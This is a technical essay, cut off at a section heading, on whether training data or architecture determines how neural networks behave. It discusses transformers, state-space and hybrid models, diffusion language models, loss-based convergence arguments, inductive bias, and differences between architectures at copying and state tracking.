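# Whether Training Data or Architecture Makes Neural Networks Behave Alike

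## The question and the ingredients of a trained model

A neural network is a program that gets most of its behaviour from training. Its designers fix a structure with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and an algorithm tunes those numbers until the program fits a large set of examples. Networks from different groups often behave alike, giving the same answers to the same questions and sometimes the same wrong answers. This may be because the groups train on much the same data, mostly text and pictures from the web, or because they use much the same design. Researchers can separate the effects of data and design by changing one and holding the other fixed.

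James Betker's short blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) makes the bluntest case for the data. Betker had trained many generative models in almost a year at OpenAI and noticed how similar the results were. He claims that nearly all models converge to the same point if they have enough weights and train on the same dataset for long enough. He concludes that behaviour does not depend on the architecture, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) or settings such as the learning rate: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." In his view, everything else is a way to use computing power efficiently to approximate that dataset, and a name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset rather than a set of weights.

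He gives two examples from image generation. Large generators built from convolutions, which process small neighbouring patches, produce the same images as generators built from transformers. Generators that produce an image piece by piece also produce the same images as generators that start from noise and clean it up.

The post reports experience, without measurements or sample images, and does not name the image generators it compares, so nobody can check how similar the outputs were. "The same point" must mean the same outputs, because two architectures don't have matching weights to compare. The post also extrapolates from image generators to chatbots. Still, the conditions (same data, enough weights, enough training) make the claim precise enough to test.

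### What "data versus architecture" runs together

At least six ingredients go into a modern language model, and the slogan "data versus architecture" names two of them.

Pretraining data is the large corpus a model is trained on first. Developers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in 19 categories. Web pages, either filtered or rewritten by machine, make up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of training. Another company's models wrote some of the rest, so two developers can share data without exchanging a corpus. NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen models, for instance, to summarise 5.4 million court cases and to turn facts from Wikipedia into quiz questions.

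Architecture is the design of a network's computation, fixed before training. The training objective, a separate choice, is the quantity that training minimises, such as the error in predicting the next token. People often confuse the two, and Betker's post does too, since its second example compares two objectives rather than two architectures. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) state in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that diffusion is a way of training a network and sampling from it, and that any suitable network can be used. The network has been a transformer for text and a state-space model for DNA.

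A trained model also depends on chance. Training normally begins from random weights and takes the examples in a shuffled order, so two runs of the same setup end with different weights and disagree on some inputs. Any comparison of two architectures needs that disagreement as its baseline. If a transformer and a recurrent network disagree no more often than two transformers with different random starts, changing the architecture has not increased the disagreement.

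Scale covers the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power. Betker's claim depends heavily on scale. It doesn't cover networks too small to fit their data, because their behavior will show the limits of their design.

Post-training, which comes last, shapes a pretrained model's behavior with examples, preferences or rewards. It can change a great deal even when the pretraining data and architecture stay the same. The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a clear example in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning (training by reward) across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot also deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits. The Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026)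 that the score on a composite index of benchmarks rose from roughly 44 to roughly 55 with no new pretraining. Someone who thinks the dataset determines everything can fairly reply that post-training examples and rewards are also data, but then "the dataset" means much more than the web text that most developers share.

### How each kind of model handles a prompt

Suppose that a prompt contains a 200-page lease, that page 3 gives a door code, and that the last line asks for the code.

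A transformer is an architecture whose attention layers can look back at every earlier token. For each token it reads, an attention layer stores a key (roughly, a label) and a value (the content). At the current token $t$ it forms a query $q_t$, compares it with every stored key, and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} \propto \exp(q_t \cdot k_j).$$

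When processing the lease, a transformer directly accesses the digits on page 3. But its store grows with every token, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

A state-space model (SSM), such as Mamba, is a recurrent architecture that compresses all the text it has processed so far into a state of fixed size. It can answer the question about the lease only if that state still contains the code after 197 more pages.

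Many current models use a close relative called Gated DeltaNet, which makes the same trade. The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, sets out its update rule. The state is a matrix $S$ that links keys to values. At each token the layer fades the old state a little, looks up what the state already holds for the new key, and writes in only the difference:

$$\tilde S = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad e_t = v_t - \tilde S^{\top} k_t, \qquad S_t = \tilde S + \beta_t\, k_t e_t^{\top}.$$

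Here $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token, so the network learns when to forget and how strongly to write. To read from the state, the layer multiplies it by a query: $y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$. The state matrix stays the same size as the text gets longer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that at about 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in their setting needs 512 mebibytes of memory, while a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 mebibyte.

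A hybrid model mixes attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers. When it reads the lease, its recurrent layers keep a running summary of the text and its attention layers retrieve the exact code. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), a study of the circuits inside such models, attention does the lookup, but the recurrent layers help build the query that determines what it looks up.

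The remaining two terms describe training objectives, and either objective can be used with any of the architectures above. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so the probability of a text is a product, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. When asked for the door code, it generates the first digit, then the second based on the first, and it cannot change either afterwards.

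A diffusion language model learns to restore masked or corrupted tokens using context on both sides. In the masked version, as Kuleshov and colleagues describe it, training draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and maximises the average of

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log p_\theta(x \mid z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the text with its gaps and $p_\theta$ is the network's prediction for the hidden tokens. Asked for the door code, such a model begins with a block of blanks and fills in several at each pass, so it may settle the end of the sentence before the digits. Some versions can also revise what they have already filled in.

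### What is in use in late 2026

Autoregressive models dominate, and OpenAI and Anthropic generally do not publish the layer designs of their strongest models. More is known about models with public weights, and the strongest of these now include hybrids. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the available sub-networks. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. In July its overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models that Moonshot compared. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines Mamba layers with attention and has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next,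 from August, has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active.

All of these models keep some attention layers, so the label "non-transformers", which people sometimes use, overstates the difference. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 24 attention layers among the 93 in Kimi K3, and finds a median share of one in four across seven hybrids of 2026. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has one attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. The Qwen Team keeps attention because it gives direct access to individual earlier tokens, which a fixed-size memory has trouble reproducing exactly. The hybrids' recurrent layers are also related. Merrill and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear (a smaller forerunner of K3) as using forms of Gated DeltaNet. Comparing a transformer with a large hybrid therefore usually tests the effect of replacing three quarters of the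 attention layers, and provides little evidence about networks with no attention.

Diffusion language models are smaller as a group, but some are sold commercially. The American company Inception launched Mercury 3 in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model is more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1 and runs at 1,068 tokens per second. Early customers use it for customer support, tutoring and web navigation. Among diffusion models with public weights, Kuleshov and colleagues list the LLaDA family at 8 to 100 billion parameters, NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion at 3 to 35 billion, and Google's DiffusionGemma at about 26 billion.

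The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) describes a model made by taking the finished weights of Gemma 4, an autoregressive transformer, and retraining them to restore corrupted blocks of 256 tokens, with the backbone unchanged. The retraining used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training, and the resulting model can still write one token at a time with only a slight loss of quality. DiffusionGemma therefore shares its architecture, pretraining data and starting weights with Gemma 4, so if the two make the same mistakes, that is only weak evidence about the effect of data. Nemotron Diffusion was also built from autoregressive models. Some LLaDA models were trained from scratch, which makes them the better test.

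### Three positions, and what hangs on them

Betker argues that training data determine how a neural network behaves. In this view, any reasonable design will closely approximate its dataset given enough capacity and training, and the choice of design affects only how efficiently it does so. A related but stronger hypothesis is that capable networks converge on a shared internal model of reality, whatever their design.

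Others hold that architecture and training objective determine at least some kinds of failure. More data will not help a network solve a problem if its architecture cannot represent the solution. Merrill and colleagues cite theory that transformers cannot robustly do state tracking, which means following a value through a long series of changes. Recurrent networks can do some state tracking, but they struggle with copying and recall because their state is bounded.

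A third view is that the outcome depends on how the ingredients interact. Many different solutions fit any dataset, and each combination of architecture and training method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of those solutions over others that fit equally well. The data determine behaviour where they are plentiful, and the bias determines it elsewhere. The Qwen Team found what looks like a small example when they trained a version of their hybrid whose attention layers had no built-in signal for the position of each token. The usual pretraining measurements showed little difference between it and the standard version, but after post-training it was much more likely to generate text without stopping.

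Which of these is right matters to anyone who counts on several AI systems not failing together, for example by having one model review code that another wrote, or by taking a vote among three. What such a person needs to know is the chance that both systems fail on the same input:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose two models each fail on 5% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25% of inputs. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, both fail on 5%, and the second model adds no protection. If the second fails on 40% of the inputs that the first fails on, both fail on 2%, eight times the rate under independence. Separate accuracy scores cannot distinguish these cases, because each model is 95% accurate in all of them.

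The three positions also have different implications for someone buying a second model to avoid repeating the first one's mistakes. If architecture and objective determine behavior, the buyer can get a good deal of independence from a hybrid or diffusion model trained on the usual web text, and such models are already for sale. If data determine it, that model will have the same blind spots as the first, and the buyer needs one trained on a different corpus, which is much harder to find when a single training run takes 20 trillion tokens. If the two interact, the benefit depends on the kind of failure. A second architecture might help with exact recall from a long document but not with a false belief that is widespread on the web.

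## Why fitting the same data should give the same behavior, and where the argument stops

Betker reports that different networks trained on the same data end up behaving alike, but does not explain why. One argument for expecting this comes from the mathematics of the training objective.

A language model $q$ reads a context $c$, meaning all the tokens so far, and gives each possible next token $x$ a probability $q(x \mid c)$. Training charges the model $-\log q(x \mid c)$ for the token that actually comes next, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be how often $x$ really follows $c$ in the source of the text. The average charge in that context is called the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

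$$-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log q(x \mid c) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log p(x \mid c)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the data's for every token. Averaging over contexts gives the expected loss:

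$$L(q) = H(p) + \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big)\big].$$

For example, suppose the source continues some sentence with "mat" 70% of the time and "floor" 30% of the time. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.611 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. A model that gives each word 50% has an average loss of 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.082 nats is the second model's KL divergence. Every other wrong split also gives a higher loss than the exact probabilities.

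So every context with positive probability has exactly one best set of predictions. The formula doesn't include the architecture, so a transformer and a state-space model that both reach the minimum must predict the same thing in all of those contexts. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, also conclude that language models that fitted their source perfectly would all converge. The argument also works for masked diffusion models if $c$ stands for the visible tokens on both sides of a gap, although those models then learn different conditional probabilities from autoregressive ones.

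### How much a small excess loss allows

Real models stop short of the minimum, so it matters how different two nearly optimal models can be. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

If a model's loss is 0.02 nats above the optimum, its average total variation distance from the data is at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. Two such models can deviate from the data in opposite directions, so they may differ from each other by up to 0.2.

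They can actually differ by about that much. Suppose the source answers a yes-or-no question "yes" half the time, and one model answers "yes" 60% of the time while another does so 40% of the time. Each has an excess loss of just over 0.02 nats, and the distance between them is 0.2. If a developer sets both models to output their most likely answer, the models will disagree every time.

Longer outputs loosen the limit further. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a version of Pinsker's inequality for stretches of $k$ tokens, in which the limit grows with the square root of $k$. At 0.02 nats per token, the limit reaches 1 by 100 tokens and so rules nothing out. However, the paper also proves a result in favour of convergence. A model that approximately minimises next-token loss produces text that no recurrent network of bounded size can distinguish from the training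 data over a window of $k$ tokens.

Measured gaps between real models are larger than in these examples. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between models from the probabilities they gave to 10,000 texts. Copies of one 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed were about 0.1 bits per byte apart, or about 0.28 nats per token at four bytes per token. Randomly chosen pairs from all model types had a median divergence of 2.2 bits per byte, but those pairs also differed in data, size and post-training, so the figure can't be attributed to architecture.

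Larger models seem to converge more, as Betker's condition of "enough weights" would suggest. Fehlauer and colleagues compared models trained from five random seeds at each of several sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size first grew more alike as they learned word frequencies, then moved sharply apart as they began to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started.

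### Rare prompts count for almost nothing in the average

The expected loss weights each context by its frequency. Suppose that one kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 contexts and that a model's average excess loss is 0.001 nats, which is a very good fit. If all of the excess falls on that kind of prompt, it amounts to

$$\frac{0.001}{1/10{,}000} = 10 \text{ nats}.$$

Ten nats is a probability ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the source always follows such a prompt with a refusal, this model could refuse with a probability of 1 in 22,000. Another model could refuse nearly every time, and their overall losses would differ by only 0.001 nats.

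Many of the prompts that matter for safety are rare in this sense. Requests for help with a weapon and prompts written to get around a model's training make up a small share of any web corpus. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that training minimises expected loss, while large-scale use makes low-probability events certain to happen eventually. If a model receives ten million prompts a day, a type of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 of them arrives 1,000 times a day.

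The 10 nats are what the average loss permits, and training need not produce anything so extreme. Rare contexts also push on the weights, and they share those weights with common ones, so a model that has learned to refuse one kind of request will often refuse a similar one. Still, there is evidence that models differ most where the data are thin. Fehlauer and colleagues found that different seeds converged on frequent words but not on infrequent ones, where they ended training less alike than they had begun. (Rare words aren't the same thing as rare prompts, but the average loss neglects both for the same reason.)

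Open-ended contexts are hard to fit too. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analysed the final layer of a language model when $k$ next tokens are equally likely. Storing this distribution takes about $k$ times as much capacity as storing one certain token. Late in training, the excess loss is also roughly proportional to $k$. So two models with a good average fit might agree closely on how to finish a stock phrase but much less on how to begin a piece of advice.

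### Inputs the data leave open

A context with probability zero doesn't affect the expected loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with an artificial language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. This gives two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training data, but a model can still complete it in a way that satisfies the first.

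The researchers trained a transformer on the language and gave it prompts of this kind. It balanced the letters 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. They then trained two more models, adding a term to the objective that pushed one towards balanced completions and the other away from them. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, yet they behaved very differently on the broken prompts. The loss therefore can't explain the 43.7%, which must come from the inductive bias of the network and its training.

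Reizinger and colleagues extend the point to contexts that are merely very unlikely. They prove that, for a certain class of text sources, a distribution can be arbitrarily close to the source in KL divergence and still lack the source's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier experiments in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models with equal pretraining loss. Larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones, and ordinary training gave better results than training designed to find a bad solution.

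The general name for this problem is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained predictors that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then stress-tested them on inputs designed to expose what a predictor relies on. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, predictors with equal held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests.

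D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures that the data cause in every good predictor from failures that occur because the data leave the answer open. In one case of the first kind that they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so using it helped a network fit them. A second architecture trained on those images would probably make the same mistake. When the data leave the answer open, a second architecture may well make a different mistake, but so might the same architecture trained with a new random seed.

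### When the optimum is out of reach

The argument also assumes that every network can represent the best predictor. If a network cannot, as with transformers on state tracking or recurrent networks on exact copying, it cannot reach the best predictor's loss, and its predictions need not match another network's.

Other limits are common to most architectures. Language models typically use one linear layer to turn an internal vector of $h$ numbers into token probabilities. Zucchet and colleagues prove that $h$ must be at least $2k$ for that layer to represent exactly every choice of $k$ equally likely tokens. Replacing attention with recurrence doesn't change this layer, so both kinds of network can only approximate distributions spread over very many tokens. Networks that look quite different could therefore make the same error because they share part of their design.

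Another difficulty is that the formula refers to the true source $p$, but training uses only a finite sample from it. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so a model with the lowest possible training loss gives the token that followed each of them a probability of 1. Such a model has memorised its corpus, much as an image denoiser with the lowest possible training loss can only reproduce its training pictures. Language models are useful because they do not reach this minimum and instead generalise, but the uniqueness argument does not explain how they generalise.

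### Reinforcement learning changes what "the same data" means

Two networks can read the same corpus in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning each model learns from the rewards given to its own answers. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) describes this difference in terms of states, where a state is a prompt plus everything written so far. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) takes its states from a fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning takes them from the current model, so they change as the model changes. Two developers can therefore use the same prompts and reward rule and still train on different text from the first step.

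A common form of reinforcement learning maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(y \mid x)/\beta\big).$$

This optimum is also unique, but it depends on the starting model. Suppose a maths problem has two correct methods that earn the same reward. One model starts by using method A 40% of the time and method B 10%, and is wrong otherwise. A second starts with the percentages for A and B swapped. If the penalty is weak, training removes nearly all the wrong answers, and the first model ends at about 80% A and 20% B while the second ends at about 20% A and 80% B. Each model still uses its original main method four times as often as the other. The starting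 model may matter even without the penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives conditions under which a standard method with a right-or-wrong reward picks the policy closest to the starting model from all those with the highest reward.

Experiments support this. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models on mixtures of maths datasets with distinct styles of solution. Reinforcement learning then amplified one style and suppressed the others. The amplified style was usually the one that had been most accurate after pretraining, but doubling the amount of one dataset in the mixture could change which style was amplified. *OctoThinker* (2025) applied reinforcement learning on maths to two transformers of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, while Llama fell into repetition until it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. Since both are transformers, the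 contrast more likely reflects their training data than their basic architecture.

Even the order of the data can matter. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on a further 500 million tokens each. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got text about harmful requests and how to criticise unsafe answers. After identical fine-tuning, the two scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Both then went through the same training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the rate at which they refused harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web copy and 24.0 for the safety copy. With reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points.

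In a further test, two copies were trained on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. The later training removed about 21 points of refusal, averaged over three benchmarks, when the safety text came last, and about 36 when it came first. The copies had the same architecture and training data, so the dataset can determine such behavior only if "dataset" includes the order of presentation. The effect may be small in practice, though. When Lu and colleagues used the same 500 million tokens to train a model already trained on 4 trillion, the protection shrank to about half a point.

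### What decides the rest

When many functions fit the training data, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. According to one theory, this bias comes mostly from the architecture. An untrained network with random weights computes some function from inputs to answers, and if the weights are redrawn many times, certain functions appear far more often than others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that these frequent functions are simple, which would explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new inputs.

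Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training preserves this preference. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, and let $S$ be the training set. If one keeps only the random networks that fit $S$ perfectly, the remaining functions have probabilities

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. On this account, the data eliminate functions and the architecture ranks the survivors. Mingard and colleagues compared that ranking with how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method of small downhill steps, arrives at each function.

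In their main experiment, a small network learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using 10,000 images. They defined a function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ functions. They then trained the network a million times from different random weights, and estimated the random-sampling probabilities with a standard approximation for very wide networks. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Similar agreement held for convolutional and recurrent networks and for several other optimizers, so the researchers concluded that the optimizer has only a second-order effect. Changing the architecture did shift the ranking. Adding a pooling step to a convolutional network made its most accurate function more likely under both methods.

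Others dispute how far this goes. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights until a network fit a small training set. Making networks wider improved the ones trained by SGD but hardly changed the randomly drawn ones, which suggests that SGD itself has a bias. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. They proved that random drawing becomes no better than ignoring the training data as width grows, but generalises perfectly as depth grows.

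In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) offer a way to reconcile the findings. They note that Mingard's result depends on strong assumptions such as infinite width, and that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples. So they varied the amount of data and used a technique from statistical physics to estimate the accuracy of a typical network that fits its training set. When they used 30 images of digits to train one network, typical solutions scored an estimated 28.5% on new images, while solutions found by gradient descent scored 58.7%. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also shrank in most of their other comparisons, which suggests that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters relatively more with more data. Their networks were tiny, with weights restricted to two values. If the pattern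 holds for language models, the choice of optimizer would matter most for kinds of prompt with few training examples, even if the corpus as a whole is large.

There is direct evidence that the optimizer also matters, though Betker's post dismisses it along with the architecture. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three image tasks in sequence. Networks trained with an optimizer called Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with the more common AdamW, even when they started from identical weights. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, where the signal is weak, the optimizer determines which of several nearly optimal functions a network learns, even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

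None of this proves that today's main architectures fill the gaps differently. Two designs can have strong but nearly identical biases, for instance if both favour simple functions. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that swapping a transformer for the state-space model Mamba barely changed the relation between a model's loss on one body of text and its loss on another, and they ask whether the two designs have distinct inductive biases. But they measured average losses, which would hardly change if the models differed only on a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 contexts.

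## Copying, recall and state tracking: tasks on which architectures fail differently

Architectures with similar average losses can still differ greatly on particular tasks. The clearest differences are in copying, which is hard for recurrent networks, and state tracking, which is hard for transformers. Researchers have proved that recurrent networks cannot copy every long input correctly and, under a standard assumption, that transformers cannot track state correctly on every long input.

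### Copying more than the state can hold

After a recurrent model has read a text, it can repeat only what its state contains. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values. Suppose a model with a 3-bit state, which has 8 possible values, has to repeat strings of four binary digits. There are 16 such strings, so some of them must leave the model in the same state. The model produces the same output from the same state, and that output can be right for only one of those strings. The model can therefore copy at most 8 of the 16 strings.

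Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the general version. For random strings of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$, every model with a state of $b$ bits has an error rate of at least

$$1 - \frac{2^b}{D^L}.$$

For a given size of state, the bound holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation per token. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings almost perfectly, and that its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length. The transformer finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that followed them.

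Real states are much larger than 3 bits. A state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the 1-mebibyte state of a Gated DeltaNet layer in *Olmo Hybrid* can hold more than half a million. The bound therefore allows a modern recurrent model to copy most documents perfectly, and a model that fails to copy them does so because of what it has learned to store.

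In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to copy random strings of letters, and the fixed-state models had trouble well short of the bound. For strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. In another test, networks trained on strings of up to 50 letters had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually, and one with a suitable positional encoding still copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly. These experiments are now dated, since the models were small and came before today's large hybrids.

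That transformer kept its place in the string by matching runs of about five letters, so its accuracy dropped when the researchers inserted a repeated run of five or more. The two architectures had learned the same task from the same kind of data but failed on different strings.

The timing of the question also mattered. In a lookup task, the network had to find a short key in a string and output what followed it. The fixed-state models did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the key came after the string, but handled them perfectly when it came before, because they could search for the key and ignore everything else. A recurrent model reading the 200-page lease would be much more likely to give the door code if the request came on the first page.

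Jelassi and colleagues then compared pretrained Pythia transformers with pretrained Mamba models of similar sizes, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting text on average. Yet the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba at copying passages of web text and at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more names. Since the training data were the same, the architecture is the most likely cause.

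### Following a series of swaps

Transformers have the opposite difficulty. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) gives an example in Python: `a,b,c = 1,2,3` followed by `a,c = c,a`. The second line swaps the values of `a` and `c`, so `a` is now 3 and `c` is 1. If the next line is `b,c = c,b`, the three values become 3, 1, 2. If the two swaps had come in the other order, the values would be 2, 3, 1. A model therefore has to apply the swaps in order, not just count them.

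A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once, so the number of sequential steps it can take stays the same however long the program is. Complexity theorists describe this kind of shallow, parallel computation with the class $\mathrm{TC}^0$, which contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using "and", "or" and "not" gates plus gates that check whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. The class $\mathrm{NC}^1$ contains $\mathrm{TC}^0$ and allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Theorists widely believe that $\mathrm{NC}^1$ is strictly larger.

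Fixed-depth transformers fall in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if their internal numbers have only about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits can track swaps among three variables. Tracking swaps among five is one of the hardest problems in $\mathrm{NC}^1$, meaning that a $\mathrm{TC}^0$ solution to it would give a $\mathrm{TC}^0$ solution to every other problem in the class. So unless $\mathrm{TC}^0 = \mathrm{NC}^1$, no fixed-depth transformer can track five variables through programs of every length, though one with more layers can handle longer programs.

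One might expect a state-space model to do better, since it updates its state token by token. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that two early designs, S4 and Mamba, are in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ as well. Both update their state by a rule of the form

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i.$$

In S4 the matrix $A$ is the same at every token. In Mamba it is diagonal, so it scales each number in the state separately and never mixes them. A thousand steps therefore multiply out to a power of one matrix in S4 and to a set of ordinary products of numbers in Mamba, and a shallow circuit can compute either in parallel. Tracking swaps requires matrices that both change with the input and mix the entries of the state, and a long product of such matrices is harder to compute this way.

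Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained small networks on a close relative of the five-variable problem. A classical recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried, as did a modified S4 whose matrix depended fully on the input. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer. Adding Mamba to a transformer to catch this sort of error therefore means adding a model with the same limit.

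Newer recurrent layers can avoid this limitation with a small change. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) begins with parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A network can solve it by storing a single number and flipping its sign each time the network reads a one. But Mamba multiplies its state only by numbers between 0 and 1, so over a long run of ones the state drifts in one direction until, at finite precision, it stops changing, while the right answer keeps alternating. Grazzi and colleagues proved that DeltaNet, the forerunner of Gated DeltaNet, has the same problem because its matrices also have no negative eigenvalues (they can shrink the state along a direction but never reverse it).

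Doubling one term in DeltaNet's update is enough to fix this. Take the key $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and compare the matrices before and after the change:

$$I - kk^\top = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left replaces two entries with their average, so they can no longer be told apart, while the matrix on the right swaps them. Grazzi and colleagues found that models of up to 1.3 billion parameters still trained stably with negative eigenvalues. Allowing negative multipliers in Mamba lets it solve parity too, but Mamba remains in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ because its matrix is still diagonal.

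Several widely used hybrids lack this fix. Merrill and colleagues used it in Olmo Hybrid but report that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not use it. The update rule for Qwen3.8-Next keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which also rules out negative eigenvalues. These hybrids may have much less of an advantage over transformers at state tracking than the theory of recurrent layers suggests.

### Tracking a pointer, then looking it up

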